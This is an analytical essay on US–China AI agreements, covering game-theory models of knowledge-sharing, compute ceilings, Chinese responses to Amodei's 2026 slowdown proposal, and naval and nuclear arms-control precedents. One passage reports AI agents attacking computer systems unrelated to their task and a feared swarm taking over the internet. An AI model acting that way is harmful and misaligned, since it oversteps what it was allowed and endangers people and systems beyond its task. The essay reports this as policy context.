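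Knowledge is worth more to a state whose rival lacks it. In one example, a unit of knowledge brings 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. A leader that shares a unit therefore transfers 0.45 per period to its rival.

Under the proposed deal, the trailing state does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one unit of older knowledge, which keeps the gap constant. If either state breaks the deal, they race from then on. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The trailing state gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

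In the example, the leader has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The deal would last 25 periods on average, and the leader would share about nine units. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth −4. If the leader starts one unit ahead, the trailing state prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If the gap is two units, both states keep the deal. If the gap is three or more, the leader breaks the deal, since it would probably win the race and would rather not share its discoveries.

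The states can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the *Goldilocks effect*. The effect requires high stakes. If the penalty for losing were 1 per period instead of 4, the trailing state would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it would fear losing too little. The effect also requires basic AI to be moderately valuable. If basic AI is worth little, a state that falls far enough behind stops competing, with or without a deal. If it is worth too much, the states race whatever the gap.

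The risk of accidents can widen the range of power gaps across which a deal is possible. When accidents would be harmful enough, the leader will share technology with a rival that is too far behind to catch up, just to stop it from experimenting. The leader's willingness to make concessions may therefore depend less on its chance of losing than on how much harm its rival's AI could do.

Money often works less well than technology as a way to keep a rival from racing. If the leader pays its rival in cash, the gap grows with every discovery, because the rival neither does research nor receives any. Eventually the rival is so far behind that it would not race even without payment, so the leader can stop paying. The rival can foresee this and would do better to start racing shortly before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so it stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies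 at each earlier point, so the arrangement fails from the start. If the leader instead makes a single large payment upfront, the rival can take the money and race.

Shared technology keeps the trailing state close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Sharing is therefore most useful when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off. If discoveries are rare, cash payments could last so long that their eventual end matters little to the trailing state. For some values in the model, only cash works.

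Some deals can hold without good inspections. This is true both in a variation where the trailing state can do research in secret and in one where it can't see whether the leader has made a discovery. A state that expects the breakthrough to take a long time may not find secret research worth the cost and the risk of an accident that exposes it. A leader whose discoveries are hidden can share one unit on a fixed schedule instead of after each discovery.

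In the model, however, neither state can act once one of them has transformative AI. The trailing state's threat to resume racing protects it only until then, so the deal can't ensure that the winner will treat it well. States that gave up nuclear weapons, by contrast, already knew what a world with nuclear-armed powers was like, and some had an ally's nuclear protection.

### What a leader could share

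To copy the NPT, a leading state would have to find AI technology that is valuable to its rival but not too dangerous to share. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states widely share any technology that has both civilian and military uses if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could enable a catastrophe. By this test, states might share medical AI but would restrict a model that could help design a pathogen.

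General-purpose models are hard to classify because the same model can have both safe and dangerous uses. Sharing safe technology is also not enough. In Stafford and Trager's model, the rival can still threaten to race because the older knowledge the leader shares brings it closer to the breakthrough. A leader that shared only medical tools might prevent misuse but would leave its rival with little ability to respond if the sharing stopped.

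The leader could also share the benefits of AI without sharing the technology, by letting its rival use models over the internet. Stafford and Trager mention this as an alternative form of compensation. It has the same weakness as cash, because the user learns little about how to build the model and the provider can cut off access at any time. Chips fall between model access and shared technology. They are usually useful for only a few years, but during that time a state that has them on its own territory can threaten to use them for a forbidden project.

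The nonproliferation plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to keep AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists and rogue states, so it offers them nothing in exchange. To restrain China and the United States, the paper relies on the threat of sabotage. The plan therefore resembles the coercive side of the NPT, with both powers denying the technology to others, but has no equivalent of Article IV, which recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

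### The same limits for everyone

The proposed superintelligence agreement would prohibit anyone from training a new model with more than 10^24 computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, released in late 2024. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could use at most 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

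Governments would enforce these ceilings by moving every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would not be much use for forbidden training.

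The agreement would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued for a little over four years, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22, which those 16 chips could complete in a week.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because they think racing to superintelligence would be worse for everyone. The gap would persist at first, since American companies could keep running their existing models and Chinese companies could not train new ones to match them. But the United States could no longer use its lead to reach superintelligence, the prospect that makes the lead most valuable to a government that expects to win.

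They estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement therefore includes a nonproliferation bargain with everyone else. Countries that join can buy and use AI chips under supervision, while exporters will normally refuse to sell to those that don't. Unlike the nuclear powers under the NPT, the United States and China would be subject to the same training limits as the other members, but they would control the rules.

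That control weakens enforcement. Their two-member governing council can order an inspection of a suspicious site or find a party in violation only by consensus, so under the current draft either member could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would have to rely on its own intelligence. If it found good evidence of a serious violation, it could take "Protective Actions" ranging from cyberattacks to air strikes without the council's approval.

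*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would prohibit, and because a treaty means little without verification and the threat of force. The superintelligence agreement provides both, but that threat is less convincing against a nuclear-armed frontrunner than against a small country. The same problem affects withdrawal. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but the United States or China could refuse. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two could install shutdown switches in each other's data centres, or keep important AI infrastructure in other countries.

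### How the gap affects each form

In the earlier catastrophe example, a wider gap reduced the compensation the frontrunner had to offer the trailing state for giving up the prize, and made equal terms less attractive to the frontrunner. In Stafford and Trager's model, the trailing state may also stop believing a promise of compensation just as the amount needed falls.

| Gap | Nonproliferation bargain | Mutual restraint agreement |
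|---|---|---|
| Nearly level | The trailing state usually refuses, because it could win | Both give up about the same, but each has a strong temptation to cheat |
| Moderate | Both may accept if the stakes are high and the leader shares technology | The frontrunner wants compensation, or limits that preserve its lead |
| Very wide | The frontrunner stops paying unless it fears its rival's accidents | The frontrunner accepts only if it fears its own AI or its rival's sabotage |
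| Growing quickly | The trailing state may race while it still can | The trailing state gains by signing early, and the frontrunner may gain by waiting |

No one can say how many months a "moderate" gap between the United States and China would be, because the units of knowledge in Stafford and Trager's example are abstract and the acceptable range shifts with the value of basic AI and how bad it would be to lose. Their more useful result is that a deal can fail on either side of that range for opposite reasons. If the trailing state refuses, a negotiator might need to offer it more technology, but if the leader refuses, a better offer to the trailing state would make matters worse.

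One agreement can also combine the two forms, applying each to different capabilities. The United States and China could accept equal limits on fully automated AI research, which both might fear, while the United States kept a lead in commercial models and shared some of the technology. The frontrunner would give up less than under a complete halt. The agreement would work only if inspectors could distinguish commercial development from the forbidden research.

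### Chips, model weights and know-how

The NPT works partly because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can produce and inspectors can measure. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities with some 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need. The United States and its partners can therefore withhold chips from states that refuse a nonproliferation bargain, and inspectors could start with the chip supply if everyone accepts limits.

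Smaller clusters of chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 H100s or more, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their own limit is 16, well within that last range. Governments would have to supplement satellite images with sales records, police investigations and whistleblowers.

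Model weights are much less like uranium. A country that gives away uranium has less of it, and inspectors can weigh what remains. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another at almost no cost, and a developer that has released them publicly can't take them back. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and many had public weights. The superintelligence agreement would prevent large-scale further training but wouldn't try to stop people from using these models.

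Public weights weaken a nonproliferation bargain because they make the leader's offer less valuable, since the trailing state may soon get something similar without a deal, and because they give other states some of the capability the bargain was meant to contain. Mutual restraint is less vulnerable as long as existing models are not dangerous. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Models have improved considerably since then, so an agreement signed now might also have to control how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

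Know-how spreads through people and publications. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could plausibly keep track of a group that size, and they have tried to contain weapons know-how before. A 1946 American law made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and after the Cold War an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical training. A new method that needed few chips could come from a small group that nobody was watching.

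How many failures an agreement can withstand depends on what it is meant to prevent. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it, yet the treaty still limits how many other countries have them. An agreement on AI systems that help with cyberattacks could also withstand a few failures, but an agreement to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence would have to work every time if a single one could destroy everyone.

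## Why trailing states object to limits that freeze the gap

A state that is behind may object even to limits that apply equally to everyone, because they could stop it from catching up. China faced this prospect in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the AI industry to slow down.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety.

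He proposed three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

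Amodei also wrote that pacing could give developers this time without sacrificing the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged the American government to deny China powerful AI chips and the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. His reason was that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he still wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

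### What Chinese officials and commentators said

The official replies were short. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry took the essay as new evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", treating an executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper the governance of AI.

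Neither reply means that Beijing thinks AI is safe. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security published an essay that same weekend on six risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. After the summit later that month, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes". *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) also quotes his hope for "a race of catching up with one another". "Brakes" could mean anything from a crisis hotline to a limit on AI training, so his remark leaves room for limits without committing China to any.

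Commentators were more explicit about the gap. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an editorial in Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The technology policy observer Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while seeking to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who warned against using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who told Global Times that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down". Because a state-backed newspaper chose these experts, their agreement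 is weak evidence about the range of opinion in China, though it probably indicates which arguments Beijing is happy to see in print.

Senior Chinese researchers returned to the subject on 2 December 2026, at a Hong Kong forum hosted by universities in Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore (Xie, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, 2026). Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount." The South China Morning Post reported his remarks, and International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) repeated them. A longer account, Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026), adds that Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gao's position makes him influential, but he was not announcing government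 policy. Another speaker, Gong Ke, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation.

Xin and Gao objected to different things. An agreement that let China catch up would satisfy Xin's objection, but Gao's applies to any general slowdown, however fairly it treats China. Beijing may share some of Gao's view. In July, more than six weeks before Amodei asked for tighter chip controls, Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) found no sign that China wanted to slow down. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. Dropping the chip controls from the proposal might therefore not have won China over.

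### How well the accusation fits

Amodei was accurately accused of wanting to preserve the American lead, as he had said so himself. Anthropic had argued earlier in the year for a "commanding lead" by 2028, which supports Xiang's stronger claim that the aim is to widen the lead.

The accusation of bad faith is weaker. Ma predicted that no company would slow down, and Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power and releasing models. But by December, Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had slowed down "at a real competitive cost", according to Faisal. These sacrifices are small, but they count against Ma's prediction.

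Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that the company competes with Chinese open models, and the American critic Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the race it wanted to slow. This interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

### A freeze, a slowdown and a ceiling

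How a limit affects the gap depends on its design. Suppose an index combines many AI tests into a single score. The frontrunner scores 100, the trailing state scores 92, and each gains 14 points a year. The trailing state is then about 7 months behind.

A *freeze* stops both states where they are, so the 8-point gap becomes permanent. The trailing state's lag in time keeps growing, because it stays at 92 points, a level the frontrunner reached 7 months before the freeze began. After a year of the freeze, the trailing state is 19 months behind.

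A *slowdown* that halves both states' speeds also keeps the gap at 8 points. But at 7 points a year, the trailing state needs almost 14 months to advance 8 points, so its lag in time eventually doubles. The longer lag matters if the first state to acquire a dangerous capability can exploit it until the other catches up.

A *ceiling* above the frontrunner's current score, by contrast, lets the trailing state catch up. If the ceiling is 107, the frontrunner reaches it in 6 months and has to wait. The trailing state reaches it about 7 months later.

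These results change if the trailing state is already gaining on the frontrunner or falling further behind. The table shows the gap after two years, assuming the frontrunner would gain 14 points a year without an agreement.

| Agreement | Trailing state would gain 10 points a year | Trailing state would gain 14 | Trailing state would gain 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Freeze | 8 | 8 | 8 |
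| Both at half speed | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Ceiling at 107 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A freeze holds back a trailing state that would have caught up, but protects one that would have fallen further behind. A trailing state should therefore object more strongly to a freeze the more confident it is of catching up.

China's confidence seems to have varied during 2026. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that in January, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu saw only a slim chance of overtaking American companies and blamed chip controls. One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. Later in the year, a manager at Alibaba Cloud put China only "100 days behind" in Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (2026). By September, the experts in Global Times attributed the American calls for a slowdown to fear of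 China's progress. If Chinese leaders believed the executives in January, a freeze would have looked better to them then than in September.

The ceiling is the best of the three designs for the trailing state and the worst for the frontrunner, which gives up its whole lead. If the ceiling were on computing power instead of test scores, a frontrunner with better methods could stay ahead with the same number of chips.

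### Where the American proposals fit

Amodei's plan combines a slowdown with pressure on the trailing state. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 8 points and slows from 14 to 10 points a year. Two years of progress would then take almost three, which would provide close to the extra time he hopes for. If the trailing state kept gaining 14 points a year, it would catch up in two years. If chip controls also held it to 10 points a year, the gap would stay at 8 points, and if they held it to 7, the gap would grow to 14 points in two years.

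The United States could therefore slow down without losing its lead only with the chip controls, which are also what most offends China. Xiang assumes that the controls would work. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, instead criticized the same plan as too favorable to China, and he would be right if enough chips got past the controls.

The plan might need weaker controls if Chinese companies depend heavily on American models. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, speculates that in that case a slowdown among American companies alone could slow everyone and preserve the American lead. It admits that there is little evidence for this and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's progress comes from American models. If the share is high, the United States could slow down without asking China for anything, although China would still be behind.

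OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 is closer to a ceiling. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move past each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. If the ceiling starts at 107 and rises by 7 points a year, a trailing state that gains 14 points a year would catch up after about 26 months, at a score of 122.

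A limit lets a trailing state catch up only if every developer has to wait there. If each developer could move on as soon as its own safeguards were good enough, a frontrunner that also led in safety research might pass every limit before its rival reached it. The gap would then remain, and the trailing state could reasonably complain that the safety test was preserving it. Negotiators would have to settle whether the limit rises for everyone at once and who judges the safeguards.

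### Countries further behind

Countries far behind both powers also have reason to object, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that tested a bomb before 1 January 1967. China, which first tested one in 1964, could therefore join and keep its weapons, but India, which first tested one in 1974, could not. India has refused to sign since 1968, objecting to this permanent division. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

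A freeze on AI would also rank countries by what they had achieved by a particular date. If the United States and China wrote the rules together, India could make the same complaint about Beijing that Chinese experts make about Washington. Such complaints need not prevent an agreement, since most developing countries joined the nuclear treaty. But India, which objected to the treaty and was able to build a bomb, stayed out and built one.

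Developing countries have so far been more concerned with access to AI than with limits on it. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance must include access for all, because the Global South is short of computing power, talent, data and money. In July 2024, more than 140 countries had co-sponsored a Chinese-led United Nations resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Chen reports that at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the Chinese representative Jia Guide again presented China as helping to bridge "AI divides".

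A ceiling that would satisfy China might do little for these countries. A country that scored 50 on the illustrative index would need four years to reach 107 even if it gained 14 points a year, and it could not gain that much without chips. Controls meant for China can make chips harder for other countries to get, as the American rule of November 2026 does for buyers in Brazil and Indonesia. An agreement that needed these countries' cooperation would have to offer them hardware or access to models, as well as room to grow.

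### The charge that China wants limits

Some American analysts make the opposite accusation, that a trailing state seeks limits to catch up. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China strongly prefers arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies comply while the Communist Party would protect Chinese ones. They also argue that China, which is behind in AI models and hardware, would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

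They consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They also cite President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology and sometimes ended up helping weapons programmes. Instead, they want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as possible. Independent estimates suggest that control of these inputs could last 5 to 10 years.

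China's behaviour since September doesn't fit the claim that it wants limits. A government hoping to slow its rival should have welcomed Amodei's essay, or at least asked for the slowdown without the chip controls. Chinese ministries instead condemned the essay, and prominent advisers later rejected slower development altogether. Dodge and Hochberg's main evidence for the claim is China's 2025 plan for global AI governance and its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. They describe these as calls for cooperation, shared technology and common rules. Shared technology would help China catch up, but it would not limit anyone's AI.

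The Chinese accusation has a similar weakness, at least when it is aimed at the American government. Chen and Qi report that in the days after Amodei's essay, President Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge. Neither government was asking the other to slow down, so critics in each country were attributing to the other side a strategy that its leaders had not adopted.

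Both accusations are reasonable as warnings about particular designs. A freeze would lock in the frontrunner's lead over a rival that was catching up, and a ceiling would let the rival draw level. The risk from cheating also depends on the design. If the trailing state secretly kept gaining 14 points a year while the frontrunner complied, it would draw level in about 7 months under a freeze, or almost 14 months if the frontrunner had agreed to half speed. Under a ceiling that both had already reached, the trailing state would take the lead at once and be 3.5 points ahead after three undetected months.

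A ceiling best answers China's objection, but it gives the United States the least time to react to a violation. The United States would therefore need better verification for a ceiling than for a freeze, and Dodge and Hochberg think even modest verification is unachievable. Their own policy of export controls has a related problem, since they admit that smugglers and cloud customers already evade the controls. Export controls at least don't require inspectors inside Chinese data centres, but they leave American AI development unlimited, so they do nothing about the danger that worries Amodei.

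The point about American courts also has limits, because a government can lawfully withdraw from a treaty. A trailing state that had accepted a freeze would then face a frontrunner that was 8 points ahead and no longer bound by the freeze.

### Making unequal limits more acceptable

A *catch-up allowance* would let the trailing state continue while the frontrunner waited. In the illustration, the frontrunner would have to wait about 7 months for full parity. The two could also agree to close only part of the gap, and a wait of about three and a half months would halve it to 4 points. For comparison, if every American company had matched Anthropic's six-week delay and no Chinese company had, the gap would have shrunk by about 1.6 points. An allowance is useful because negotiators can bargain over its length, but the frontrunner has to stop first and trust the trailing state to stop when the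 allowance ends.

China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes another kind of catch-up period, a pause to strengthen defences when a new model goes well beyond the state of the art. China would promise the same restraint if one of its models took the lead. The essay responds to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. In exchange for Chinese restraint, the United States could let selected Chinese companies have their code tested by Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, and usage would be capped.

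This would make the gap less dangerous without making it smaller, so it should be much easier for Washington to offer than parity. It would not satisfy a government that objected to being second. *Before parity* also predicts, from the history of nuclear weapons, that credible governance talks will have to wait until China has comparable capabilities. If that is right, a ceiling could help create the conditions for serious talks, but the United States would have to agree to it before those talks could begin.

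*Expiry dates* turn a permanent disadvantage into a temporary one. If a freeze ended after two years, a trailing state that had been keeping pace would still be 8 points behind, with the same prospects as before. One that had been gaining 18 points a year would reach parity after four years instead of two. But an expiry date would offer little reassurance if the frontrunner used the two years to stockpile chips. If it restarted at 20 points a year while the trailing state managed only 14, the gap would grow by 6 points a year. Expiry dates would therefore work better alongside limits on chips, although these would not resolve Forethought's worry that both states would race as the date approached.

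*Shared safety research* requires less of both sides. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Under OpenAI's proposal, sharing safety methods would also help the trailing state pass each limit when the frontrunner does, which would weaken the trailing state's complaint that the safety test was rigged. Stafford and colleagues find that partial improvements in safety can encourage riskier deployment, which is a reason to keep the limit in place while the two sides share their methods.

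Proposals for what to limit may already overlap somewhat. Gao would restrict systems that can change their own objectives or exceed their design, and in November Amodei proposed speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. A limit on something that neither country yet has would be set above the frontrunner's current level, so it would leave China room to catch up. Such a limit would still be hard to apply, because the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set for it, as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong panel, warned.

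Relief from export controls would address China's complaint most directly, and how much it would set back the United States depends on whether the two have also agreed to a ceiling on AI capability. Suppose extra chips raised the trailing state's speed from 14 to 18 points a year. Without a ceiling, it would draw level in two years and then pull ahead. With a ceiling at 107 points, it would reach the ceiling after 10 months instead of 13. The frontrunner would lose its lead under the ceiling even without the extra chips, so supplying them would end that lead only 3 months sooner.

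That is true only while the ceiling holds. If it collapsed, the state that had been trailing would be level with its rival and pulling ahead by 4 points a year. The United States could reduce this risk by renting out computing power from data centres it controls, or by releasing chips in stages as inspectors confirm compliance. Either way, China would depend on continued American goodwill. Salib and Goldstein expect China to refuse permanent second place, which suggests that it would want at least some of the chips on its own territory.

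## What arms control and negotiation research show

States have signed arms treaties that left them behind a rival, though China may refuse permanent second place in AI. In 1922 Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one. The Soviet Union, by contrast, agreed to limit its long-range missiles in 1972 only after it had caught up with the United States, and in 1987 it gave up a class of missiles in which it was ahead.

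### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed warships. Britain still had the strongest navy, but the American economy had overtaken the whole British Empire's in 1916. When a conference opened in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations with a detailed plan. Tadashi Nakatani writes in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online that Hughes wanted a ten-year halt to construction and a fixed ratio of 10:10:6 between the American, British and Japanese fleets.

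By Japan's count, the existing fleets stood at 147 for Britain, 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan. Britain still accepted equality with the United States because it expected to lose its lead and come third if the race continued.

Japan could not afford the race either. Its naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. But its admirals thought they needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners made much the same calculation, so they insisted on 60 percent. EBSCO gives the final limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. The disputed 10 percent was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size allowed.

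At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted a limit of 60 percent of American or British capital ship tonnage in return for a ban on further fortifying American, British and Japanese islands in the Pacific. Without stronger bases in Guam and the Philippines, the American fleet would have struggled to reach Japan early in a war. The United States gave up little by agreeing to the ban, since Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes expected Congress to refuse the money for those bases anyway.

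The United States also knew how far Japan would compromise. The Defense Department's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* describes how a secret American bureau decoded a telegram of 28 November in which Tokyo authorised its delegates to accept 60 percent if pressed. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week after the bureau had read the telegram. The code-breakers helped the United States get the best terms available, but Tokyo was willing to accept them because it already preferred them to an arms race.

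The treaty is good evidence that a state able to outbuild its rivals can obtain unequal terms. But the American lead was less secure than it looked. Congress had pushed President Harding into calling the conference, and he was counting on a foreign refusal to help him get money for more ships.

Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later, almost 15 years after it was signed. A Japanese statement preserved in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, called the inferior ratio "detrimental to our national prestige" and a source of lasting discontent. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito told Washington that Japan wanted to abolish ratios. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) expressed regret but conceded that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

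A change in who governed Japan, and in how much they resented second place, was enough to end the deal, even though Japan had not become rich enough to win an arms race. Its finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, still thought it could not afford one, and rebellious soldiers murdered him in 1936.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* reports that the Soviet Union refused because a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union had also refused the Baruch Plan, an American offer to put atomic energy under international control.

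The gap in missiles then closed within six years. The first three rows below add up the land-based and submarine-launched missiles that President Nixon reported to Congress in 1971. The last row, from Garthoff's *SALT Treaties*, gives the launchers covered by the 1972 agreement, including those under construction.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1,398 | 331 |
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,349 |
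| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,790 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 2,348 |

The United States proposed talks in December 1966, but the Soviet Union did not commit until May 1968, when it could expect to match the United States. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. In May 1972 they produced a five-year freeze on missile launchers and a permanent treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences.

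By then the United States was behind in launchers, and the gap was growing. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, puts Soviet deployment at about 200 land-based missiles a year. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have added another 1,000 during the five years of the freeze, while the United States had no plans to add any.

Senator Henry Jackson complained that the agreement left the United States at a four-to-one disadvantage in payload, the weight that each side's missiles could carry. Kissinger, in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, replied that the deal should be judged against the outside option of having no agreement, under which the Soviet advantage would have grown. He also pointed out that the freeze stopped nothing the United States had planned and would expire at about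 the time the new Trident class of submarines was ready.

The two sides were closer to parity than the launcher counts suggest. The United States had more bombers, and it had begun putting several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. It tested these warheads successfully while the talks were delayed in 1968 and 1969, about five years before the Soviet Union could. The agreements did not limit the number of warheads on a missile. The lack of a limit fits the claim that a frontrunner won't accept limits on what it does best, although Nixon's report also describes unresolved disputes about how to verify a ban.

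Missile defence fits the claim less well. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy believed the United States had an advantage in it because of better electronics and computers. But in 1969 the Senate approved the first two sites only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The following April, the United States proposed low and equal limits, which the Soviet Union accepted in principle. When Congress then looked willing to pay for more sites, American negotiators asked for four sites to the Soviet Union's one, and later for two to one. The Soviet Union insisted on equality, and the two sides agreed to two sites each, with 100 launchers per site, which they later reduced to one site each. The American technological lead brought no better terms because it was doubtful that Congress would ever pay to use it.

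The treaty lasted 30 years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* records that the United States withdrew in June 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. The withdrawal relied on a clause that officials interested in a future American advantage had insisted on in 1972. The launcher freeze was meant to last only five years. SALT II, the treaty intended to replace it, was never ratified, but both governments broadly observed its limits.

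The two governments later switched positions on a freeze. In 1982 Leonid Brezhnev called for one, and President Reagan refused because he thought the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". American supporters of a freeze believed the two sides were about level. Each government had rejected a freeze when it believed, correctly or not, that it was behind.

### The INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20s, mobile missiles that could reach all of Western Europe. The United States had no comparable missiles in Europe. In 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side should have any such missiles. The Soviet Union would have had to destroy hundreds of missiles, while the United States would only have had to cancel a deployment that had not yet begun. The Soviet Union refused.

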